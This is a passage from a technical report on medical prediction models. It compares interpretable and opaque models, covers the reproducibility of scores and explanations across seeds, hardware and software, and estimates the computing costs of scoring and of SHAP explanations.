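A point score is a formula with small whole numbers for weights, so a clinician can add it up by hand. The invented patient in the first section had log-odds weights of 0.3 for age, 0.7 for family history and 0.5 for dense breasts. If 0.3 is worth one point, these round to 1, 2 and 2 points. Her 5 points give log-odds of −4.0 + 5 × 0.3 = −2.5, or a risk of 7.6%, the same as before. Rounding changes the result for other women. The original formula gives 4.7% to a woman with only the age and family history terms and 3.9% to one with only age and density, but both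 have 3 points and so get 4.3%.

Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a fitted logistic regression tends to produce inaccurate scores. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches for the whole-number weights that fit the data best. One of its scores predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five items, four that each add one point and one that subtracts a point. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

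Point scores often turn measurements into yes-or-no questions, so similar patients can get different scores. The pancreatic cancer score in the previous section gives no points for a weight loss of 4.9% and full points for 5%.

Other interpretable models consist of if-then rules. In a decision tree, each answer leads to another question or to a final risk category. *No silver bullet* argues that the path of answers, which seems to explain the result, can include any number of conditions that made no difference to it. Suppose a tree asks whether the patient is over 60 and then whether a tumour marker is raised, and everyone with a raised marker ends up at high risk. The path for a 70-year-old with a raised marker is "over 60, raised marker", although a 40-year-old with a raised marker would get the same result. A program can quickly find and remove the unnecessary conditions, but a doctor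 reading the path may not notice them.

### One curve per feature

A generalised additive model replaces the fixed weights of logistic regression with curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to one feature. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary logistic regression. Curves help when risk does not rise steadily with a feature, a pattern that a straight line cannot represent. For example, a hypothetical model might add 0.9 to the log-odds for a haemoglobin of 8 g/dL, nothing for 14 and 0.5 for 19, because both very low and very high values are dangerous. The developer can print each curve as a graph, and a clinician can read off how much the patient's value added. Some versions include a few terms for pairs of features. Neural additive models use a small neural network to fit each curve, so a model can contain neural networks and still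 be readable.

The best-known medical argument for interpretable models comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues' work on predicting death from pneumonia. A neural network had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed treatment might have sent them home. In an additive model, a doctor can see the asthma term and remove it.

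Doctors noticed this pattern because it was surprising. A curve that reflects hospital routine but matches what they expect would probably go unchallenged. Removing a term may also leave some of its effect in other terms. If the data include inhaler prescriptions, the curve for those prescriptions may contain part of the asthma effect.

### Naming the findings first

An image has no list of features for which to draw curves, so a concept bottleneck model uses a network to produce one. Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues (2025) write the design as y = f(g(x)) in *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models*. Here, g is usually a CNN that estimates named findings, called concepts, from the image x, and f is usually a simple formula that calculates the result y from those concepts alone.

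Suppose a network gives a mammogram a 0.9 probability of showing a mass, 0.8 of a star-shaped outline and 0.1 of suspicious calcium, and the formula is −4.0 + 1.5 × mass + 2.0 × outline + 1.0 × calcium. The total is −0.95, which corresponds to a risk of 27.9%. If the radiologist decides that the outline is smooth, she can make a correction that a heatmap doesn't allow, setting that concept to 0 and lowering the risk to 7.2%.

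Kirpichenko and colleagues adapted the design to predict when an event will happen. They put the concepts into a Cox model, a standard formula for survival data in which each feature multiplies the patient's hazard by a fixed factor. A concept with a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the hazard. In their experiments, this model was more accurate than a network that learned the same concepts but did not have to base its prediction on them.

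However, only the second part of a concept bottleneck model is interpretable. The radiologist can see that the network detected a star-shaped outline but not why, so the first part has the same problems as any other CNN. The concept estimates can also carry hidden information, called leakage. Kirpichenko and colleagues train the two parts together and pass on the network's raw concept scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Training may therefore shift the score for "mass" slightly to encode other information that helps the prediction, which would mislead a doctor who reads the score as the probability of a mass. Experts also usually have to label the concepts in the training images, and the model can't use a pattern that nobody has named.

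### Health records

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for well-prepared tables of meaningful features, where she finds little difference between simple and complicated methods. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

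*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared simple and elaborate ways of using health records on eight prediction tasks from EHRSHOT, a public dataset from one institution. Three tasks were to predict a hospital stay of at least seven days, a transfer to intensive care, and a readmission within 30 days of discharge. The other five were to predict a first diagnosis of a particular disease within a year.

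The simplest approach counted how often each of 388 categories of diagnoses and drugs appeared in a patient's record, once for the past year and once for everything earlier. Two programs, LightGBM and TabPFN, made predictions from these 776 counts. LightGBM adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and TabPFN is a network trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables. The second approach was CLMBR, a Transformer that reads the record as a sequence of events. In the third approach, one language model summarised the patient's history in words and a smaller one made a prediction from the summary. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each approach for predictions made from each patient's earliest eligible visit.

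| Task | Counts | Transformer | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| High blood pressure | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood fats | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

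The count-based models did best on five tasks, though barely for intensive care, and the language models did best on three. The language models had their largest lead for lupus, but only about 100 of the 3,864 patients developed it. On another measure, which depends more on false alarms among the highest-ranked patients, the count-based models did better for lupus. When the researchers used each patient's latest visit instead, readmission became too rare, so they dropped it. Of the remaining seven tasks, the count-based models did best on four, the language models on two and the Transformer on one.

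These results suggest that a model loses little on such tasks by ignoring the exact order of events. They don't show that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones, because neither LightGBM nor TabPFN is interpretable. LightGBM combines hundreds of trees, too many for a person to follow, and TabPFN, which produced four of the count-based models' five wins, is a Transformer. Gao and colleagues describe the count-based models as interpretable, but they needed SHAP to explain LightGBM, and their comparison includes neither logistic regression nor an additive model. The language models were also small and from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

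Using counts as inputs still makes a prediction easier for a doctor to check. When SHAP attributes much of a pancreatic cancer prediction to gallbladder disease in the past year, the doctor can look for it in the record, although SHAP's weaknesses still apply.

### A five-factor model for children's head injuries

HACHI, a method from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), produces formulas that a person can follow. It uses doctors' notes, which contain many facts missing from coded records. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, explain that the difficulty is choosing among the endless questions one could ask about a note.

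In HACHI, a language model picks out phrases associated with the outcome and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a history of smoking. It uses the notes to answer each question for every patient. A program then fits a logistic regression and replaces a question when a new one improves predictions for patients outside the training data. After each round, clinicians and data scientists inspect the result and change the instructions.

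The team used HACHI to predict which children arriving at an emergency department after a head injury had a brain injury. A CT scan can show a brain injury but exposes the child to radiation. The data came from two campuses of one children's hospital and initially included 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without.

The first model had an AUC of 0.92, but two of its five questions were suspicious. One asked whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, so the answer partly depended on how doctors write notes. The other asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover from the CT scan that the model was supposed to help them decide whether to order. Many children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis or scan results. When the team removed the children whose notes already contained the answer, the same model's AUC fell to 0.88.

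In the second round, a normal result on the coma scale appeared to raise the risk. The team then required each weight to point in the direction that the language model predicted from its medical knowledge. The AUC stayed at 0.90, so the requirement did not reduce accuracy. But clinicians can no longer treat sensible directions as evidence that the model is right, because the procedure imposes them.

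The third model had an AUC of 0.93 at one campus and only 0.71 at the other, which supplied a quarter of the patients. Giving both campuses equal influence raised the second figure to 0.86 and left the first unchanged. The final model has these five factors:

| Factor | Weight (log-odds) | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of consciousness | +1.58 | × 4.9 |
| Altered mental status | +0.73 | × 2.1 |
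| Headache | +0.25 | × 1.3 |
| Head trauma | +0.08 | × 1.1 |
| Normal gait | −0.22 | × 0.8 |

The new model's overall AUC was 0.91. PECARN, the rule emergency doctors most often use for this decision, had an AUC of 0.75 when the language model extracted its items from the same notes. With the threshold set to catch 91% of the injured children, the new model cleared 81% of the uninjured. PECARN caught 94% and cleared 56%. The new model could spare many children a scan, but it would miss about 9 in every 100 with a brain injury, and PECARN's designers wanted to miss as few as possible.

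Even five factors need some explaining. "Head trauma" can be informative even in a model for children with head injuries, because about 5% of the cases Feng and colleagues studied had no reliable history, for example when nobody had seen what happened. The weights also depend on how the team built the model. The weight for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 in the third round to 1.58 in the fourth, while the AUC hardly changed. Because the team deliberately collected almost as many injured children as uninjured ones, the model's risk percentages would be far too high in an ordinary emergency department unless someone recalibrated it.

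HACHI did less well at predicting kidney injury after surgery. Its ten-factor model had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for an established model. At a threshold that identified 92% of the patients who developed kidney injury, it correctly classified only 31% of the rest as low risk.

Feng and colleagues also tried more complicated formulas on the same kinds of questions and found no improvement. Their main comparisons did not include a deep network that reads the whole note, so it is still uncertain how much accuracy a model loses when it is limited to five questions. According to UCSF's *How new AI framework can help doctors build better tools* (2026), each team needed less than eight hours of review, and the researchers plan to test the models in clinical settings. So far they have tested the models only on past records from their own institution.

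### Images

Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, but argues that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. In mammography, however, AsymMirai, which Rudin helped to develop, ranked women by risk less accurately than Mirai did, even though it is only partly interpretable.

*Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening* rates interpretable models as the best way to explain a network, but notes that researchers have traditionally preferred other methods because interpretable models may perform worse. That belief can persist if it discourages researchers from testing it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used any explanation method, mostly Grad-CAM, and that interpretable designs remain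 largely unexplored.

In the same review, models with explanations outlined tumours slightly more accurately than those without, with average overlap scores of 0.916 and 0.891, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498). The comparison is also weak evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate, because adding a Grad-CAM heatmap to a finished network doesn't change its predictions.

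Some of the best evidence on concept bottleneck models in clinical use comes from ultrasound scans of unborn babies. To estimate growth, a clinician has to capture a standard view that shows certain anatomical landmarks. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, built a model that outlines the landmarks, identifies which are present, suggests how to improve the image and assesses whether the view is good enough. They trained and tested it on 9,352 labelled images, then evaluated it prospectively on 100 videos.

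The model classified 96.3% of cases correctly and judged the quality of the views about as well as clinicians did. Its explanations were less reliable, matching those of expert clinicians in 74.2% of cases, and a panel of clinicians found 75.0% of them useful. For the outlines, the figures were 83.3% and 72.4%. A concept bottleneck model can therefore give a wrong explanation for a correct classification, even though its design is meant to prevent this.

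The study shows that a model can base its output on named findings and still match clinicians, but its task suits this design. The standards for a good view already consist of named landmarks, each of which the clinician can check on the screen. There is no such list for predicting five-year cancer risk from a normal mammogram.

### The argument over principle

Rudin objects to post hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some patients. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a clinician cannot tell whether the patient in front of her is among the other 10%.

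Interpretable models also let people find mistakes. The HACHI team noticed the leaked scan results because "brain bleed" was one of five items on a list. Simple models are easier to use correctly, too. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 items, so if staff mistyped 1% of items, over half of the forms would contain an error. A rule with three conditions, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

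Rudin wrote that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. But her examples came from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, mostly with data in tables, so they are weaker evidence about scans. A readable formula also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its errors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment in which participants, who were not clinicians, used a model to estimate apartment prices. They were less likely to catch obvious mistakes when they could see the model's formula.

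The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Clinical tests showing that these drugs worked were enough to justify using them. Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it did not. London therefore calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when it means accepting less accurate ones. He wants hospitals to limit each system to tasks on which it has proved accurate, and to test it in prospective trials that measure patient outcomes.

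London also reads the pneumonia case differently. London argues that the network's prediction was correct, because patients with asthma were less likely to die under normal hospital care. The mistake was using that prediction to decide who needed the care, which a proper test of that decision would have exposed. This is a fair point, but somebody has to think of the test, and a visible asthma term in the model makes that more likely.

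Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that an accurate system benefits nobody if clinicians won't use it or misread its output, so a less accurate system that they understand could do more good. Experiments are needed to show whether it does. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with the scanner or the patients. One good trial is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, which is a reason for more testing. London also wants more testing.

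Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a prediction for an individual patient. They recommend thorough validation on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Mirai's overestimates of risk support their position, because comparing predictions with patients' outcomes reveals the error, which a heatmap does not show.

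But validation can miss errors that people can see in a readable model. The first HACHI model reached 0.92 because the same leaked diagnoses were in both its training and test data. A test at another hospital would probably have revealed the problem only if fewer children there arrived with a diagnosis.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to both Rudin and Ghassemi's group. It argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. The claim about accuracy depends on studies of clinicians at work, and the claim about justification is harder to accept if the approximation is wrong for the patient concerned.

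Rudin and Ghassemi's group disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both distrust post hoc explanations, and the case for validation applies to point scores as much as to deep networks. Rudin proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would suit cancer imaging, where it is still uncertain how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model would lose. It would also have required the health records benchmark to test a model that a doctor could follow, which it never did.

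## Repeatable scores and explanations, and what they cost in computing

Training the same network design twice on the same patients usually produces two different models. Even if they are equally accurate overall, a woman's risk may be 4% according to one and 6% according to the other. If her clinic offers MRI at a risk of 5% or higher, she would be offered a scan only if the clinic used the second model.

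*Critical Artifacts Improve Reproducibility of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models on CASF-2016*, a study of models used in drug research, distinguishes between getting exactly the same numbers and getting ones that agree within the expected uncertainty. A doctor who runs one model twice on the same scan will expect exactly the same score. After the vendor retrains the model, she can only expect the new score to fall within some range of the old one, and for a single patient that range can be wide.

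### Random starting points

Training starts with random weights and goes through the patients' records in random order. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so the same seed produces the same starting weights and the same order. The choice of seed has no medical meaning.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much the random seed changes individual patients' predicted risks. They simulated patients with known risks and trained each kind of model 100 times on the same 500 patients, changing only the seed. For each test patient, they took the range covering the middle 95% of the 100 predictions. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the range was about 11 percentage points wide for a small neural network and 14 for a larger one. A logistic regression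 fitted by a deterministic procedure gave each patient the same risk every time. All the models classified 73% to 74% of patients correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the instability.

When the researchers drew a fresh sample of 500 patients for every training run, the ranges grew to 39 and 49 points. Logistic regression then varied too, by 26 points. Miller and Blume describe the effects of the seed and new data as comparable, but in these figures the seed has a much smaller effect.

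Variation between retrained models changes a patient's care only if it moves the predicted risk across a treatment threshold. Miller and Blume therefore also calculate a flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about which side of the threshold a patient is on. If 30 of 100 models put a patient above it and 70 below, 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is about 42%. In real data on deaths after a heart attack, the neural networks' predictions varied most for patients far above the 7% threshold, whose treatment would have been the same despite the variation.

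Performance on rare conditions is more sensitive to differences between training runs. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained a network 20 times to identify heart rhythms from electrocardiograms. Its average AUC across 12 rhythms varied by about 4 points, but its AUC for one rare group of rhythms varied by 20 points, from 0.77 to 0.97. Only 14 test recordings showed that group, so a few changes in rank could change the AUC substantially. But all 20 networks were tested on the same 14 recordings, so the variation came from training.

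A single run can also mislead researchers about which method is better. In *AdaSwitch3D*, a study of software that outlines breast tumours on MRI, the spread between random seeds was larger than most differences between the methods. The new method outperformed its practical rivals with seed 42 but did worse than several of them with seed 123. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* reports an extreme case, in which a network for staging Alzheimer's disease from brain scans had an accuracy of 29% with one seed and 53% with another. According to *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a review, most studies in that field neither say whether they fixed the seed nor report several runs.

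### Equally accurate models that disagree

Model multiplicity is the existence of many equally good models for one task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of network type and dataset, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,500 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate one in their group.

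The copies often disagreed about individual cases. Copies of one network type gave different diagnoses for 1.2% of blood cell images, and copies of another did so for 50% of breast ultrasound images. The ultrasound networks had only 546 training images, which probably explains much of the gap. Copies also agreed on some wrong answers, so agreement between models is not enough evidence that a diagnosis is right.

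Choosing a different method causes further disagreement. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods to estimate the probability of a blood clot in the leg for 6,087 patients. All five used the same six facts about each patient, and their AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.84. One patient's probability was 3% by one method and 37% by another. Both are above the 2% at which doctors investigate further, so the decision would have been the same. For a second patient, the decision would have depended on the method. Ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that tends to give less extreme predictions, gave 2.8%, while ordinary logistic regression gave 1.1% and a neural network 1.2%. Part of the variation came from two poorly calibrated methods, but the two logistic regressions and the neural network had the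 same AUC and were fairly well calibrated.

Even a simple model's predictions depend on which patients it is trained on. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used data from 500 patients to build a logistic regression that predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack. They then repeatedly drew 500 patients at random from the same group, allowing repeats, and rebuilt the model each time. For a patient whose original predicted risk was 20%, the rebuilt models' predictions ranged from about 0% to 80%. With 40,830 patients, the range was 15% to 25%. The small model's AUC was 0.82, slightly better than the large model's 0.80, so choosing by AUC would have favored the less stable model.

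Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, add that unstable models tend to be miscalibrated in new patients, so a hospital has reason to care about instability even if it installs one model and never retrains it.

### Rounding and software updates

Most trained networks draw no random numbers, so the same scan should give the same score. Small differences can still arise because computers round after every addition, which means the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

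Most deep learning runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among many small units. The order in which a GPU combines the partial sums affects the last digits of the total. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that one GPU usually repeats its own results, but that two types of GPU may use different routines and round differently inside their arithmetic units. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, does not guarantee that its deep learning library gives identical results on different types of GPU. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) warns that when several customers share a GPU, one customer's result may depend on what the others are running.

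Numerical differences in a finished risk model's scores are usually tiny. A risk of 4.7% might become 4.700002%, which matters only to a patient whose risk is almost exactly at the threshold. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical images, treating a numerical difference as harmless unless it changes the leading answer.

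Training magnifies these differences because each adjustment of the weights builds on the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a single bit of one starting weight led to a very different final model. In *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate benign from malignant findings in mammograms. They fixed the seed, software and hardware, so that only the GPU's own variation remained. The AUC still differed by up to 4.77% between runs.

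Software updates have a similar effect. The *Reproducibility* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, does not guarantee identical results between releases, or between a GPU and an ordinary processor. PyTorch also has several routines for calculating attention in a Transformer, and does not guarantee that their results match exactly.

Language models are the most sensitive to rounding differences because each word they write influences the next, so a difference that swaps one word can change the rest of the text. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines, which traced most of the variation in online language models' output to the number of users. A server processes requests in groups whose size changes with demand, and that size affects the rounding. A hospital could therefore send the same note twice and receive two different summaries. If a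 second model calculates the risk from the summary, as in the health records benchmark in the previous section, the risk may change too.

### Explanations that change between runs

With many features, SHAP software can try only a random sample of the orders in which they could join. In the invented two-feature model from the section on explanation methods, feature A received 2 points when it came first and 8 when it came second, so its correct share was 5, and B's was 6. Software would calculate both orders here, but suppose it drew four orders at random. A's share could then be 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5 or 8, and in 5 of every 16 runs the chart would wrongly show A as more important than B.

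The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the computing. In this example, the error is 1.5 points with four orders and 0.75 with sixteen. LIME also relies on random sampling and has the same weakness. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM use no random sampling in their standard forms, so on one computer they normally return the same map for the same network and scan.

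Fixing the random seed makes the chart identical every time but doesn't remove the sampling error, so a clinician would have no sign that factors A and B might rank in the opposite order with a different seed. Running the method several times and showing the spread is more honest.

Retraining a model also changes its explanations, for example when one version relies on haemoglobin and the next on haematocrit. Miller and Blume warn that an explanation may then describe an arbitrary version of the model rather than a stable pattern.

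Models can also have similar explanations but different scores. In the study of leg clots by Yusufujiang and colleagues, a blood test called D-dimer and the presence of another likely diagnosis were the most important features in all five models. A list of top features would have looked much the same for the patient whose probability was 3% in one model and 37% in another.

### New scanners

A model can also give a woman a different score because a different machine took her mammogram. Mirai's developers corrected for this, but only for two types of Hologic machine. Avendano, Marino and colleagues (*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, 2024) tested Mirai at a private hospital in Mexico that used machines from both Hologic and the Italian company IMS.

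| Machine | Women | Cancers | C-index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 2,425 | 65 | 0.63 | 0.55–0.70 |
| IMS | 685 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.41–0.69 |

Mirai ranked women imaged on the IMS machines hardly better than chance. But with only 11 cancers, the confidence interval runs from worse than chance to better than the Hologic result, so the study does not establish a difference between the machines. No woman had a mammogram on both machines, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

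Mirai's scores were lower on the IMS machines. To pick out roughly the 10% of women at highest risk, the researchers needed a threshold of 3.3% on Hologic and 1.7% on IMS. The lower scores may be correct, since 1.6% of the IMS group developed cancer, compared with 2.7% of the Hologic group, and Mirai predicted the number of cancers in each group almost exactly. But a hospital that copied its threshold from one machine to the other would flag a very different share of women.

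Scanning the same people twice is a better test. The lung cancer review cites a study in which only 31% of radiomic measurements, which people define in advance, stayed stable on a repeat scan, compared with 84% of the features a deep network had learned. Radiomic measurements are easier to explain because they have names, but in this study they were much less repeatable.

### Leakage

Some published results fail to hold up because of leakage, which is unrelated to randomness. Leakage means that information from the test cases reached the model during training, so the reported accuracy is too high. Rerunning the same program on the same data gives the same inflated figure, and the problem appears only when somebody tests the model on truly new cases.

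The children's head injury model leaked because doctors' notes already contained the scan results. Leakage can also occur when researchers split their data. If a woman's 2019 mammogram is in the training set and her 2021 mammogram is in the test set, the network may recognise the breast instead of the signs of risk. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the data by patient before doing anything else.

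*R-Net* (Ayon, Ahad and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 99.37% for a small CNN that sorts microscope images of bowel tissue into six classes. The researchers used another network to add artificial images to the 2,228 real ones so that the classes would be equal in size. They divided the images into five parts and tested on each in turn. The first part contained 768 images, and five parts of that size make 3,840, far more than the number of real images. Many of the test images must therefore have been artificial, and the generator had probably learned from real images that were also in the training set. The accuracy for new patients could be much lower.

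Public datasets can cause a less obvious kind of overlap between training and test data. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, a study of software that outlines brain tumours, compared two models whose developers had split the same public dataset differently, so much of one model's test set was likely to be in the other's training set. The researchers discovered the overlap only when they first compared the models. They then used only the cases that neither model had been trained on, which took little extra work.

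### What the remedies cost

Developers can set the software to use only deterministic operations. In the mammography experiments of Eryılmaz and colleagues, this lengthened one training run from 304 to 364 minutes, the largest slowdown, and made another slightly faster. They report the maximum slowdown as 16%, which is a share of the longer run; relative to the shorter run, it is 20%. Developers can also rewrite only the operations whose results vary. Shkolnikov replaced the library's version of a pooling step with custom code that always gives the same result.

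A deterministic run with a fixed seed gives the same answer every time, but a different seed would give a different answer. Shkolnikov instead calculated the starting weights from a formula and fixed the order of the training cases, and repeated runs on the same hardware then produced identical networks. With the order still random, the formula alone narrowed the AUC range for the rhythm group with 14 recordings from 20 points to 11.5.

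Averaging several models reduces the arbitrariness itself. If five networks differ only in their seeds, their average score varies less than a single network's by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The 11- and 14-point ranges that Miller and Blume measured would shrink to roughly 5 and 6 points. Training, scoring and explaining would each take five times as much computing. The average would still depend on the choice of training patients, which all five networks share.

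Averaging the predictions of many versions of a model can change a decision. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted formula gave a risk of 5.1%, but the average over versions built from resampled data was 4.7%.

Several models can also be used together by issuing a result only if they all agree and otherwise referring the case to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this with groups of two, five and ten networks. It generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable, but it left some cases without a prediction and did not catch errors that all the networks shared. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes using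 resampled data during training to make a single network more stable, which would avoid running several networks for every patient.

Freezing versions takes almost no computing, but someone has to record the whole setup. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* lists the seed, the GPU and the exact version of each main software package. The GPU software versions for one step of *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* were not kept, so nobody can fully reconstruct that step. A frozen system also misses security fixes and improvements, and a hospital may not be able to buy the same GPU again when the old one fails.

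### The time an explanation takes

An exact SHAP calculation has to consider every combination of known and unknown features. Twenty features, such as laboratory values or regions of a mammogram, have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. The times below assume that one pass through the network takes 0.2 seconds, or 0.6 seconds if it also calculates gradients, and that the software fills in the unknown features only once per combination.

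| Explanation for one patient | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, every combination | 1,048,576 | 58 hours |
| SHAP, sampled | 2,048 | 7 minutes |
| SHAP, sampled, ensemble of five | 10,240 | 34 minutes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 with gradients | 30 seconds |
| Grad-CAM | 1 with gradients | under 1 second |

The sampled figures are too low for typical use because SHAP usually averages over a group of comparison patients. With 100 of them, the 7 minutes would become more than 11 hours.

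Batching saves time because a GPU can process many altered copies of a patient's data at once. If 32 copies take one second together instead of 6.4 seconds one after another, the 7 minutes fall to about one minute. The GPU's memory limits the batch size, and changing the batch size may change the last digits of the results.

Gradient methods are faster because one backward calculation through the network covers any number of features. But they measure something somewhat different from SHAP, and Grad-CAM gives no information about laboratory values.

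Models made of decision trees have their own version of SHAP. It processes all the combinations of features together as it moves down each tree, so the work grows with the number and depth of the trees instead of doubling with every added feature. For 500 trees with 32 end points and five levels each, it takes roughly 400,000 simple steps, which a laptop completes in a fraction of a second. Because it does not sample the combinations, repeated runs give the same result. The developer still has to choose how to treat unknown features.

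### What hardware each model needs

Producing a score takes much less computing than training the model. The main constraint is often memory, which depends on how many learned numbers the model has. The table assumes four bytes per number for the first three models and two bytes, which is common for large models, for the others. The tree model and the language models represent typical sizes, not particular products.

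| Model | Learned numbers | Memory for them | Enough to produce a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features | 21 | 84 bytes | Any computer |
| Boosted trees, 500 trees | about 47,000 | 0.2 MB | Any computer |
| CNN (ResNet-18) | 11 million | 44 MB | Ordinary PC, faster with a GPU |
| Transformer for cancer records | 1.3 billion | 2.6 GB | One modest GPU |
| Small language model | 8 billion | 16 GB | One GPU with 24 GB |
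| Large language model | 70 billion | 140 GB | Several large GPUs |

A CNN needs more computing than its memory use suggests. ResNet-18 needs more than 400 billion multiplications to process the four views of a mammogram, which takes almost half a second on a chip that does a trillion per second. A language model runs once for each word or part of a word it writes, so a 200-word summary takes more than 200 runs.

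Reported training times vary with the data as well as the model. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, lists about 6 hours for an RNN on an NVIDIA V100 GPU with 32 GB of memory and 24 hours for a Transformer on the newer A100 with 80 GB. The mammography CNNs of Eryılmaz and colleagues took between 5 and 7 hours each. Ayon and colleagues trained their small CNN on a mobile workstation, with images of only 64 by 64 pixels. These figures do not show which kind of network needs less computing, because the tasks differ, and 31% of the studies in the cardiovascular review did not report their hardware.

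### A hospital server or a cloud service

A screening centre that examines 20,000 women a year with the network from the timing example would need 67 minutes of GPU time to compute all the scores. Sampled SHAP explanations for everyone would take 2,276 hours, or 11,378 hours with an ensemble of five, which is more than one GPU can do in a year. If the centre explained only the 10% with the highest scores, the ensemble would need 1,138 hours.

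At an assumed cloud price of $3 an hour, the scores would cost little more than $3 a year, the ensemble explanations for the top 10% about $3,400, and those for everyone about $34,000. If a server with a suitable GPU costs $10,000 and lasts five years, it becomes cheaper than the cloud above around 670 hours of use a year. Paying staff to maintain it would raise that threshold considerably. A clinic that only needs scores has little financial reason to buy a GPU.

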